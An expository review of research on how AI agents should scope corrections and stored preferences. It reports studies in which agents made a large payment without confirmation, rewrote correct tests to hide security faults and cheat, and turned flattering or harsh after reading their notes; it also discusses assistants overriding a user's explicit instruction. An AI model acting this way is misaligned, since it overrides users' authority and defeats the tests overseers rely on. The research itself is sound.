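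Losey and colleagues acknowledge that people's objectives can change from task to task and even from day to day. QuickLAP assumes only that preferences stay fixed during one episode, so its designers could reset the weights afterwards, though people would then have to repeat their corrections. Systems that change only the current action avoid lasting damage by design. Examples are Sharma and colleagues' planner, which uses temporary costs, and shared control, in which a person and a robot steer together. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises shared control because the user's corrections don't alter the robot's long-term behaviour, but that is an advantage when the correction is about a wet floor.

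Forgetting a correction is also risky. If the person wanted to protect her laptop from spills, a robot that treats her words as a passing order will carry tea right past it tomorrow. Neither remembering nor forgetting is safe for every correction, and a person might say "stay further from the laptop" whether she means it for the moment or for good.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers could test whether a robot treats a correction as an order or as evidence by correcting it once, then changing one feature of the scene at a time without correcting it again. After one correction while carrying coffee past a laptop, the robot would repeat the trip. It would then carry a book past the laptop, carry coffee past a paper notebook in the laptop's place, and make the original trip again the next day. An identical robot that never received the correction would make the same trips, so any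 difference between their paths must come from the correction. A robot that treats corrections as orders for the moment would take the same path as the uncorrected one on every trip. If the corrected robot keeps its distance from the laptop with coffee but not with a book, it has connected the correction with liquids.

ReCouPLe ran a test of this kind by swapping the cube colours, and Masked IRL did so by adding random changes to irrelevant data. In both cases, the researchers already knew the right answer because they had chosen the preference. For a real correction, they would need to ask the person which path she wanted on each later trip, before she saw what the robot did. They could then count separately how often the robot returned to the short path when she wanted the wide one, and how often it took the wide path when her reason no longer applied. The results would support treating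 corrections as orders if most people wanted the short path back as soon as the situation changed, and learning from corrections if people usually wanted the robot to keep its distance on later trips too.

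## How far should one remark reach?

A researcher can ask a person which later trips she meant her correction to cover, but a working agent usually has to judge this from the remark itself. Suppose a traveller tells her booking assistant, "Nothing before nine, please." If the assistant applies the remark only to today's flight, it may offer her a 6 a.m. departure next week, and she will have to repeat herself. If it applies it to every trip, it may hide the only flight that would get her to a funeral on time.

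When an assistant applies a remark too narrowly, the person has to repeat it, which is annoying but easy to notice. Applying it too widely can go unnoticed, since the traveller may never learn about the flight she wasn't shown. An assistant could avoid the first error by applying every remark everywhere, or the second by forgetting every remark, but it is hard to reduce both at once.

### Speaking to someone who will act alone

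In their mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues link the reach of a remark to the horizon, H, which is the number of decisions the speaker expects the agent to make after one utterance. A guide can see the first patch of mushrooms a tourist will visit but not the later ones. She chooses the words that maximise

(1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward.

The present reward is what the tourist can expect from the visible patch, and the future reward is what he can expect from a random patch. If H is 4, he makes one of his four choices in the visible patch, so the present reward gets a quarter of the weight.

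Suppose green mushrooms are worth 2, red ones 0 and blue ones −2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Each patch holds three of the nine kinds. Today's patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a plain blue one (−2). The table shows how well three possible remarks would work on a tourist who takes them at face value and usually picks whatever seems best.

| Remark | Present reward | Future reward | Total at H = 1 | Total at H = 2 | Total at H = 4 |
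|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is best if the tourist will visit only this patch. But just a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and in the others he has to pick at random. The remark about green doesn't help in this patch, which has nothing green, but about three quarters of patches contain a green mushroom. The remark becomes the best choice at H = 4.

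Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated all 84 possible starting patches. Instructions led to higher rewards at short horizons, and descriptions did at longer ones. The advantage of instructions at H = 1 was small because, with only three mushrooms, a single feature often identifies the best one. This advantage grows with the number of options.

A listener can also reason back from a remark to estimate the horizon. Suppose the guide can make only the three remarks in the table and chooses between them with the noisy-choice rule at β = 3. She would give the instruction 66% of the time if H were 1 and 18% of the time if H were 4. A tourist who initially thought these horizons equally likely would be 79% sure that H is 1 after hearing the instruction, and 99% sure that H is 4 after hearing "Green is worth 2". He would learn almost nothing from "Spots are worth 1", since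 the guide would say it about a third of the time in either case.

The tourist in this example already knows what each mushroom is worth. The listener in the study doesn't, so it considers every set of weights w together with every horizon:

P(w | u, patch) ∝ Σ P(u | w, patch, H) × P(H) × P(w),

where u is the utterance and the sum runs over the possible values of H. This is the Rational Speech Acts calculation with the horizon as an extra unknown. After an instruction, the listener suspects that the guide was thinking only about the visible patch and draws cautious conclusions about other mushrooms. After a description, it generalises more confidently.

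### What the mushroom guides said

The researchers recruited 119 people to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed their comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 utterances. An itinerary showed whether the tourist would visit no more patches, one more or three more, and the guide picked a remark from menus containing nine instructions and 16 descriptions. Guides favoured instructions when there were no more patches to visit and descriptions when there were. All but three guides used both.

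The researchers then gave these utterances to several simulated listeners. The table shows each listener's average reward in future patches. A listener who knew the value of every mushroom would earn 1.75. In a second test, the listeners used what they had learned as a starting point for trial and error. Regret is the total reward they missed over 25 choices.

| Listener | Future reward | Regret |
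|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Takes words at face value | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Assumes a fixed H (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.91 | 9.76 and 9.67 |

One fixed-horizon listener always assumed that H was 1, and the other always assumed that it was 4. Inferring H worked better than either assumption. It even produced slightly higher future rewards than knowing H, apparently because people didn't choose their words exactly as the model predicted. But the difference was only 0.01, and knowing H led to lower regret, so it is safer to conclude that a listener loses little by having to infer H.

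Most of the benefit of reasoning about the speaker came from instructions. A literal listener can't use "Take the spotted red one" in a patch without that mushroom, but a pragmatic listener can infer something about the value of spots. The guides also departed from the model by preferring true descriptions to exaggerated ones, even when exaggerating would have earned the tourist more.

The study used one utterance at a time, a small menu and nine kinds of mushroom. It also leaves out much of what makes scope difficult, because the horizon is only a number of decisions and doesn't specify the situations in which a remark applies. Green was worth 2 in every patch, so a true description could never be applied too widely. A traveller who says "nothing before nine" might want that rule followed for ten years of bookings but still make an exception for a funeral. The experiment shows that people's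 wording reveals whether they are thinking beyond the present case, but a listener also needs to recognise exceptions.

### Teaching a language model where feedback stops

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this problem in language models. They found that a model with an instruction such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in its prompt often followed it in situations where it didn't apply.

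The training method C3PO pairs one sentence of feedback with three sets of requests. GPT-4 writes requests the feedback applies to, as well as near misses that look related but fall outside its scope. An existing dataset supplies unrelated requests. If the feedback asks for specific Python questions to be answered with code and no explanation, "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope, a question about C++ libraries is a near miss, and a question about the Haitian revolution is unrelated.

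The model answers every request as it normally would. For the requests in scope, it also rewrites its answer to follow the feedback. Training then minimises

preference loss on requests in scope + λ₁ × copying loss on unrelated requests + λ₂ × copying loss on near misses.

The copying losses are low when the model keeps giving its original answers. The preference loss comes from a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

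−log σ(log [π(new) / π₀(new)] − log [π(old) / π₀(old)]).

"New" is the rewritten answer and "old" is the original one. π₀ is the model's probability for an answer before training, π is its current probability, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the new answer and halves that of the old one, the loss falls to 0.22.

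The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and scored the two errors separately. The in-scope score, from −1 to 1, measures how much better the model follows the feedback than it did originally. The out-of-scope score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the model's behaviour changes on requests where it should stay the same.

| Method | In scope (higher is better) | Out of scope (lower is better) |
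|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about relevance | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten and unchanged answers | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Preference loss alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

C3PO did better on both measures than fine-tuning on the rewritten answers. Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, it reduced unwanted changes by 70% but lost about a sixth of the in-scope improvement. Stephan and colleagues also average the in-scope score with one minus the out-of-scope score. C3PO gets 0.71 and prompting gets 0.59. A model that ignored the feedback would get 0.50, which is better than the 0.40 for the preference loss alone.

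GPT-4 wrote the near misses for both training and testing and scored most of the answers, so the results partly measure agreement with GPT-4 about when a remark applies. The remarks in the published examples also include the conditions under which they apply. "Stop using emojis", said while drafting an email to a boss, would be harder to handle because GPT-4 would have to guess the condition the speaker left out.

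### Using a preference that doesn't apply

Assistants with persistent memory face this problem in every conversation, because they include stored preferences with each new request. Suppose someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help her sleep. The stored preference is related to her request, but using it would lead to a poor recommendation.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark for measuring such mistakes. Each item pairs a request with a stored preference, and the model must decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions ("support") or build the whole answer around it ("dominate"). The researchers generated 8,255 pairs and used a human-checked set of 953 for testing. The table shows how often people and models chose the right label.

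| Respondent | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The models did badly on "ignore" even when prompted to consider whether each preference applied. With several stored preferences, people labelled the whole set correctly 73% of the time, while no model did so more than 6% of the time. The results only partly support the researchers' claim that stronger models are worse at ignoring preferences, since the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest on "ignore" in the test with one preference.

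Feng, Gan and colleagues treat the use of memory as a problem of pragmatic inference. If the user wanted rhythmic music to fall asleep to, she would probably have mentioned it, because most people who ask for sleep audio want something calm. Their method, RP-Reasoner, lists several things the user might want and ranks them in two ways. The first ranking is by how close her actual request is to the one she would have made if she wanted that thing, as judged by a language model. The second is by how plausible each possibility is given her stored preferences. RP-Reasoner then chooses the possibility whose two ranks have the lowest total.

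In tests with several preferences, models handled every preference correctly in an average of 24.0% of answers with RP-Reasoner, compared with 6.7% with step-by-step reasoning alone. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the success rate was 73% with RP-Reasoner, 48% with a plain prompt, and 13% with a prompt that included a reminder to check relevance. Because these cases were all past failures, they can't show how often RP-Reasoner would spoil answers that were already good. On RPEval, RP-Reasoner caused the assistant to leave out a relevant preference in a few more cases.

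### Remembering a preference without using it

Assistants also make the opposite mistake of applying a remark too narrowly. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) opens with an example in which an assistant learns about a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email. When she later asks for a Thai dish, it recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

The researchers wanted to know whether such an assistant has forgotten the allergy or remembers it without using it. They gave 16 systems conversation histories for 50 invented users and tested 1,000 preferences, each in two ways. For a pollen allergy, one prompt was "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" and the other was a request for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. An answer to the picnic request passed if GPT-5 judged that it took the allergy into account better than an answer from the same model without any memory.

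The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% with the whole conversation history in its prompt. Mem0, a program that extracts short facts from conversations and retrieves them later, raised this to 54.6%. Systems were especially poor at using preferences about health and therapy, although they recalled the therapy ones well.

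Recall depended more on how the user had revealed the preference. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% of preferences users stated directly and 80.9% of those it could infer from a conversation on a related topic. It recalled only 56.1% of those that appeared as a passing detail in another task, for example in the text of an email.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni then examined 722 cases in which Mem0 had recalled a preference but failed to use it. They first added the original conversation to the prompt, and if that didn't help, they added the preference in plain words. The original conversation was enough in 31% of cases, which suggests that Mem0 hadn't retrieved the right information for the new request. Adding the plain statement worked in another 53%. In the remaining 16%, the model still didn't act on the preference.

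This helps reconcile the study's results with those of RPEval, in which models rarely left out a relevant preference. RPEval put a short statement of the preference directly in front of the model. The later study placed it in a long history, where the system had to find it and work out why it mattered. Models seem to use a plainly stated preference readily, whether or not it applies, but often miss one when they have to infer its relevance.

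The two studies also reward different behaviour. In *Know It, Act on It*, the preference should have affected the answer to every picnic-style question, so an assistant could have done very well by mentioning every stored preference in every reply. The researchers may also have overstated the failures, because a generic answer that already avoided pollen would be hard to beat, even with memory.

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test both kinds of error with the same users. They created histories for 200 synthetic users from more than a million anonymised social-media interactions. Some tasks require a personal answer, while others check that the assistant holds back, for example by not mentioning a user's interest in facial surgery when it recommends a hotel. They warn that a model may overuse personal information more as it gets better at using it, which they call an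 "over-personalization tax". In their tests, adding a memory system increased this overuse for some models and reduced it for others.

The benchmark also tests how long a remark should apply. A user can ask the AI in a social-media feed to show less of a topic, and the researchers check whether it still complies after 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days. Other tasks test whether an assistant stops using a temporary interest, such as planning a trip, once the reason for it has passed. But a language model inferred these preferences from the interactions, so no real user confirmed when an interest had ended.

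### When agents write their own notes

In the RPEval tests, the researchers supplied the preferences. Many current agents write their own notes about users, and they can also get the scope wrong when writing them. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five Claude models and GPT-5.6. Each agent completed a harmless scripted task and wrote a note about it. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a task outside the scope of the original conversation.

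In one experiment, agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." In a later session, the agent faced a serious decision, such as whether to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The system prompt included an instruction to be careful with irreversible actions. The table shows how often agents acted without asking in 100 everyday scenarios, with no memory, with a transcript of the earlier session, or with their own note.

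| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Liang and colleagues distinguish two causes. An agent can write a note that is broader than what the user said, or it can apply a memory beyond its stated scope. The transcripts isolate the second cause because they contain exactly what the user said. Given transcripts, most models still acted without asking much more often than with no memory.

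The notes were usually too broad as well. One read that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The researchers rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the original request, by an average of two levels on a five-level scale. In terms of the horizon model, the agents had turned a remark about one chore into a rule for every future decision. Narrower wording didn't prevent unsafe actions, which agents took 79% of the time with the narrower notes and 86% of the time with the broadest.

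Emotional conversations had similar effects on later judgements. In some sessions, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness. With notes from these sessions, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. In other sessions, a user complained that uncritical feedback had let errors through. Notes from those sessions led Opus 4.7 to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

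The agents also overgeneralised procedures. In ten sessions, they correctly updated outdated software tests for working code they couldn't edit. They then received code with a security or safety fault and a correct test that exposed it. They should have left the test alone and reported the fault. Without memory, Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 3% of cases, usually by changing the test to expect the wrong result. It hid the fault in 82% of cases with its own notes, but in only 1% with the transcripts. In one case, agents rewrote a test so that it approved a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. Opus 4.8's notes from the same kind of repair also raised its cheating rate from 29% to 74% on a separate benchmark with contradictory tests.

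These tests show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The researchers wrote the scenarios to expose the problem, and a prompt encouraged the agents to keep notes that would help in future sessions. Some of the users' phrases, such as "you don't need to keep asking me", sound like permission for more than one chore. A rule about small deletions might have been what the user wanted, as long as the note recorded that the stakes were low.

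### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to store the condition with the preference. A note could read, "The user doesn't want to confirm deletions of her own scratch files," and leave payments out. The results for the narrower notes suggest that this works only if the agent also respects the limit when it acts. A condition can also be too specific. If the note mentions only the to-do file, the agent will ask again about the next scratch file.

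Keeping the full transcript preserves every condition, and in Liang and colleagues' tests it usually caused less harm than keeping notes. But GPT-4o-mini seldom acted on preferences it had to find in a full history, and acted on them much more often when given Mem0's short facts. Because the studies used different models and tasks, we can't tell from them how large the trade-off is. They suggest that a model is more likely to act on a condensed preference, even where it doesn't apply.

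Another remedy is to show the agent only relevant memories. Memory systems often judge relevance by similarity of meaning, which can cause both errors. If a user asks for sleep audio, the system may retrieve their liking for rhythmic music, which shouldn't affect the answer. It may also miss a pollen allergy when the user asks for a picnic spot, because the two have little in common. For preferences that users had stated directly, nearly half of the cases in which Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't use it happened because it failed to retrieve the right conversation.

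Asking the model to reason about relevance first can make it too cautious. In Stephan and colleagues' experiment, this halved the changes to out-of-scope answers but cut the in-scope score from 0.677 to 0.402. RP-Reasoner did better by considering how the user would have phrased each possible request, though it too missed a few more relevant preferences.

Training on out-of-scope cases also makes the model follow feedback less well where it applies, if the method simply adds examples of unchanged behaviour. Adding these examples to ordinary fine-tuning halved the out-of-scope score, but the in-scope score fell from 0.470 to 0.367. C3PO combined them with comparisons between old and new answers and did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures. A stricter version made the model match all of its original word probabilities on out-of-scope requests, which substantially reduced its ability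 to follow the feedback where it applied.

### Measuring both errors together

To show that a remedy reduces both errors, researchers would need to test the same memory in situations where it should and shouldn't apply. For example, after a user has told an agent to delete a scratch file without asking, they could give the agent one task involving another scratch file and one involving a payment. The agent has applied the remark too narrowly if it asks about the file, and too widely if it makes the payment without asking. The user should say before the test which actions she meant to allow, as with corrections to a robot.

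Liang and colleagues' experiments contain only the second kind of task, so an agent that deleted its notes would score as well as one with no memory. *Know It, Act on It* contains only cases where the preference matters. RLVF and RPEval include both kinds, but language models wrote most of their cases, and nobody asked the person who made a remark how broadly she meant it to apply.

Most remedies have a setting that makes them stricter, such as a relevance threshold or the λ weights in C3PO. Changing it may only reduce how often a system applies remarks too widely by making it miss more valid uses, or the reverse. Researchers could run each system at several settings and compare how often the systems overreach when they miss the same share of valid uses. A better method would overreach less often, whatever that share is.

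The best setting depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability that a remark covers the new case, an agent should apply it when

p > cost of applying it wrongly / (cost of applying it wrongly + cost of not applying it when it should).

Suppose wrongly deleting a scratch file is twice as bad as asking the user an unnecessary question, and making a mistaken payment is 999 times as bad. The agent should then delete the file without asking if it is more than 67% sure that her permission covers it, but it should be more than 99.9% sure before making a payment without asking.

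## When the agent may have misread the speaker: obey, infer or ask

A traveller who has twice asked for JetBlue tells her assistant to book the Delta flight. She may have misread the list, or she may have a reason the assistant doesn't know, such as a colleague on that flight. The assistant can book Delta as instructed, book JetBlue because it thinks she would prefer it, or ask her which she wants.

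### When inferring beats obeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. In the paper's model, a person who knows her own preferences orders an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to comply. She follows the noisy-choice rule, so she sometimes orders something other than what she wants. The inferring robot updates its belief about her weights after each order, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

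The earlier example of the loyalist and the hurried traveller shows how this leads to disobedience. One list has a JetBlue flight with a stop, worth 2 to the loyalist and 0 to the hurried traveller, and a nonstop Delta flight, worth 0 to the loyalist and 2 to the hurried traveller. The assistant initially treats the two travellers as equally likely, and β is 1.

| Request | Odds that she is the loyalist | Expected reward, JetBlue | Expected reward, Delta |
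|---|---|---|---|
| "JetBlue" | 7.4 to 1 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| "JetBlue" again | 55 to 1 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| "Delta" | 7.4 to 1 | 1.76 | 0.24 |

After the third request, the assistant is still 88% sure that she is the loyalist, so it books JetBlue against her instruction. An obedient assistant would follow the instruction even if it was a mistake.

Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot's model is correct, the inferring robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one. They do equally well only if the person never makes mistakes. In that case, the inferring robot considers only weights under which all her orders were best, so the latest order is best too. The less reliable the person is, the more the inferring robot eventually gains, though it learns more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence.

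The proof counts only the reward from the chosen action, so it gives no value to the person's wish to make the decision herself unless the designer adds a feature for that.

### What a missing feature does

The assistant in the table considered only two explanations for the Delta request, and neither involved a colleague. If the speaker made the request because of a colleague, the assistant mistook a deliberate choice for a slip. Milli et al. simulated this kind of error with ten actions and ten features. A robot that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could earn less than an obedient robot. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it would have with the correct features, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

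A wrong assumption about how reliable the person is can be less harmful. If the robot acts on the weights under which her orders are most likely, the error doesn't change its actions, because it only scales all the weights by the same factor. The error can change the actions of a robot that averages over its whole belief, as the optimal one does, because the assumed reliability affects how quickly orders outweigh the robot's prior.

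The robot can sometimes detect that a feature is missing. If three flights differ only in price, no weight on price makes the middle one the single best choice, so a traveller who asks for it has either made a mistake or cares about something else. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether any weights would make it the best action. If too many orders fail this check, the robot concludes that its features are inadequate and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot earned more than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

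The check would miss the case of the colleague, because a preference for nonstop flights explains the Delta request well enough. The assistant would learn nothing from the check about why she really asked.

### Assuming that the person is teaching

Even with the right features, an agent can misunderstand what the person is trying to do. People who know that a robot is learning from them may choose actions to inform it, while people who don't know just do the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which is safer for the agent to assume when it doesn't know whether the person is teaching it or just doing the task.

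In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. Someone who is only walking would be equally likely to take either route if grass were allowed, and would always take the pavement if it weren't. A robot that assumes this and starts from even odds becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden. Someone who is teaching would walk on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it is. A robot that assumes she is teaching therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden, but that certainty is unjustified if she was only walking.

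The pragmatic listeners described earlier take the same risk when they interpret words, because what a speaker leaves out is informative only if she chose her words with the listener in mind.

Milli and Dragan prove that four combinations of person and robot always rank in this order, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. The person teaches and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot takes her actions literally.
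3. The person just acts and the robot takes her actions literally.
4. The person just acts and the robot assumes teaching.

The proof takes three steps. A robot that assumes teaching is the best possible partner for a teacher, so this pair does at least as well as a teacher with a literal robot. A teacher with a literal robot does at least as well as someone who just acts with the same robot, because the teacher adapts to the robot and the proof assumes that adapting never makes things worse. The literal robot is the best partner for someone who just acts, so this pair does at least as well as the same person with a robot that assumes teaching. Mistaking a teacher for someone who just acts is therefore never worse than the opposite mistake.

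They then used recordings of 60 people moving through a grid towards a goal. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their route, and they often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles. As the proof predicts, the robot did significantly worse when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed that they weren't. But even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the rewards slightly more often than the robot that assumed teaching. The proof doesn't predict this difference, which was not statistically significant.

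Part of the explanation is that the teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, still enough to beat the literal robot. So real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers hadn't identified.

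A model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily help. A mixture of the two models fitted the demonstrations far better than either alone, but it didn't improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan also prove that a better predictor can be worse at inference. Their counterexample works equally well with travellers. Of three loyalists, two say "the JetBlue flight" and one says "the nine o'clock". Of six hurried travellers, two say "the nine o'clock" and four say "the nonstop".

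| Model | Loyalist says "nine o'clock" | Hurried traveller says "nine o'clock" | Belief that a "nine o'clock" speaker is hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at predicting words | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| Worse at predicting words | 1/3 | 2/3 | 67% |

The upper model matches how often each group uses each phrase. But only "the nine o'clock" is ambiguous, and two of the three people who said it were hurried, so the lower model assigns more probability to the right answers overall. It benefits because the sample contains more hurried travellers, which the assistant's even prior does not account for.

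These results come from routes on a grid, and they don't show that pragmatic interpretation of language fails. Lin and colleagues' speaker model clearly improved predictions from flight requests, though their travellers had a financial reason to be informative. An ordinary customer who says "the nine o'clock" may not be trying to teach the assistant their preferences. An assistant can partly correct for this by inferring the speaker's horizon, as the mushroom listeners did.

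### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Sometimes the person has stated the goal explicitly, and the doubt is whether she foresaw the present situation. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward function as evidence about what its author wants, gathered in the environment she had in mind. They assume that

P(stated weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in the original environment by a robot that follows the stated weights).

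In their example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in a world without lava, so the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is harmless.

The robot must then act under that uncertainty. In this example, it earns 10 for reaching the target and loses 1 per step. The straight route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, while the route around the lava takes eight.

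| Possible weight on lava | Reward, straight route | Reward, way around |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −14 | 2 |
| 0 (as written) | 6 | 2 |
| +20 | 26 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 |

A robot that follows the written reward goes straight through. A robot that averages over the three possibilities does too, because the good and bad cases cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here means going around.

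In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It also coped with a misleading sensor. Two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain during training, but afterwards one of them registered lava as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected. The method worked even when the designer had no feature for lava and the robot had only raw observations. It worked less well when the stated reward depended on a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The robot's candidate rewards were weighted sums of the raw observations, which made them harder to match to behaviour planned from the classifier's labels.

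Worst-case planning can also make a robot avoid good outcomes, since this one would have walked around the unfamiliar cell even if it had been a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a better use of the uncertainty than avoiding everything new.

The same reasoning applies to a spoken rule. A traveller who said "Nothing before nine" while planning business trips gave no evidence about whether she would take an earlier flight to a funeral. An assistant that knows this shouldn't silently hide the early flight, since her rule may not apply, but it has no grounds for booking that flight either.

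### When the person is still finding out

All these methods assume that the person already knows what she wants, even if she sometimes errs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In one example, a viewer tries several film genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. An observer tries to infer her true reward function from her choices, without seeing how much she enjoyed each film.

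They consider two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can do almost as well as the learner by assuming that her latest choice is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, if her total loss after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's is at most 1 + f(T). For instance, if f(T) is √T, after 100 films she has lost at most 10 points and the observer at most 11.

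However, the observer can't recover the rest of her preferences. If she watches only thrillers, she may like only thrillers, or she may like every genre equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to learn the full reward function of such a learner. This seriously limits an assistant that must choose when no thriller is available.

The other kind of learner follows the noisy-choice rule, using estimates of her own rewards that gradually become accurate. She keeps choosing other genres at rates that reflect how much she likes them, so the observer can estimate differences in reward from the frequencies. If she picks thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30%, and β is 1, the estimated difference is log 0.6 − log 0.3, or about 0.69. When her own total error grows no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, as long as no genre becomes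 vanishingly rare, so its average error shrinks towards zero. The observer must know β, and she must have tried every option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer can also match her choice probabilities with a similarly small total error.

These are proofs about choices, with no language or experiments. They also assume that her true tastes are fixed and only her knowledge of them changes. The observer never intervenes, so the proofs don't cover an assistant that overrides her early choices, which would give her less chance to discover her tastes.

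### When a question is worth asking

Often the agent can simply ask. In the earlier example of Anna, Ben and Carla, the assistant was 81% confident that its user would want the JetBlue flight, so its best guess had a 19% chance of being wrong. Suppose a wrong booking counts as a loss of 1 and her answer would settle the matter. Booking without asking then has an expected loss of 0.19. The assistant should ask if the time and irritation of a question amount to a loss of 0.10, but book if they amount to 0.25, perhaps because she is asleep.

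In general, the assistant should ask when

(p − q) × cost of an error > cost of the question,

where p is the chance of an error without asking and q is the chance that remains after the answer. A conclusive answer makes q zero. Suppose instead that the assistant misunderstands one answer in ten. Asking then reduces the chance of an error from 0.19 to 0.10, a saving of 0.09, and the question is no longer worth 0.10. If the ticket were non-refundable and an error cost 3, the saving would be 0.27, and asking would be worthwhile even at 0.25.

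A question can also reduce uncertainty without being useful. Asking whether the user is more like Anna or Carla would help the assistant learn her tastes but wouldn't change the booking, because both would want the JetBlue flight next week. A useful question would distinguish Ben from the other two.

The players in Lin and colleagues' flight game faced a similar choice. A wrong guess scored 125 points less than a correct one, and asking for another description took 20 points off their score. If that description had guaranteed a correct guess, asking would have raised their expected score whenever the chance of guessing wrong exceeded 16%.

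The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it partway through the work. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of short tool-use tasks.

| When the missing information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
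| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start. According to the paper's abstract, nearly all of this value is gone after that point, but at 30% the information still provided about a quarter of the original benefit. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more gradually, and supplying it near the end was worse than never supplying it. Some of these groups were small, so the exact values are uncertain. Even so, an agent should resolve doubts about the goal before starting work that depends on the answer.

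### Do language agents ask?

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues gave agents office tasks with incomplete instructions and let them ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively, too late to get most of the benefit of learning a missing goal.

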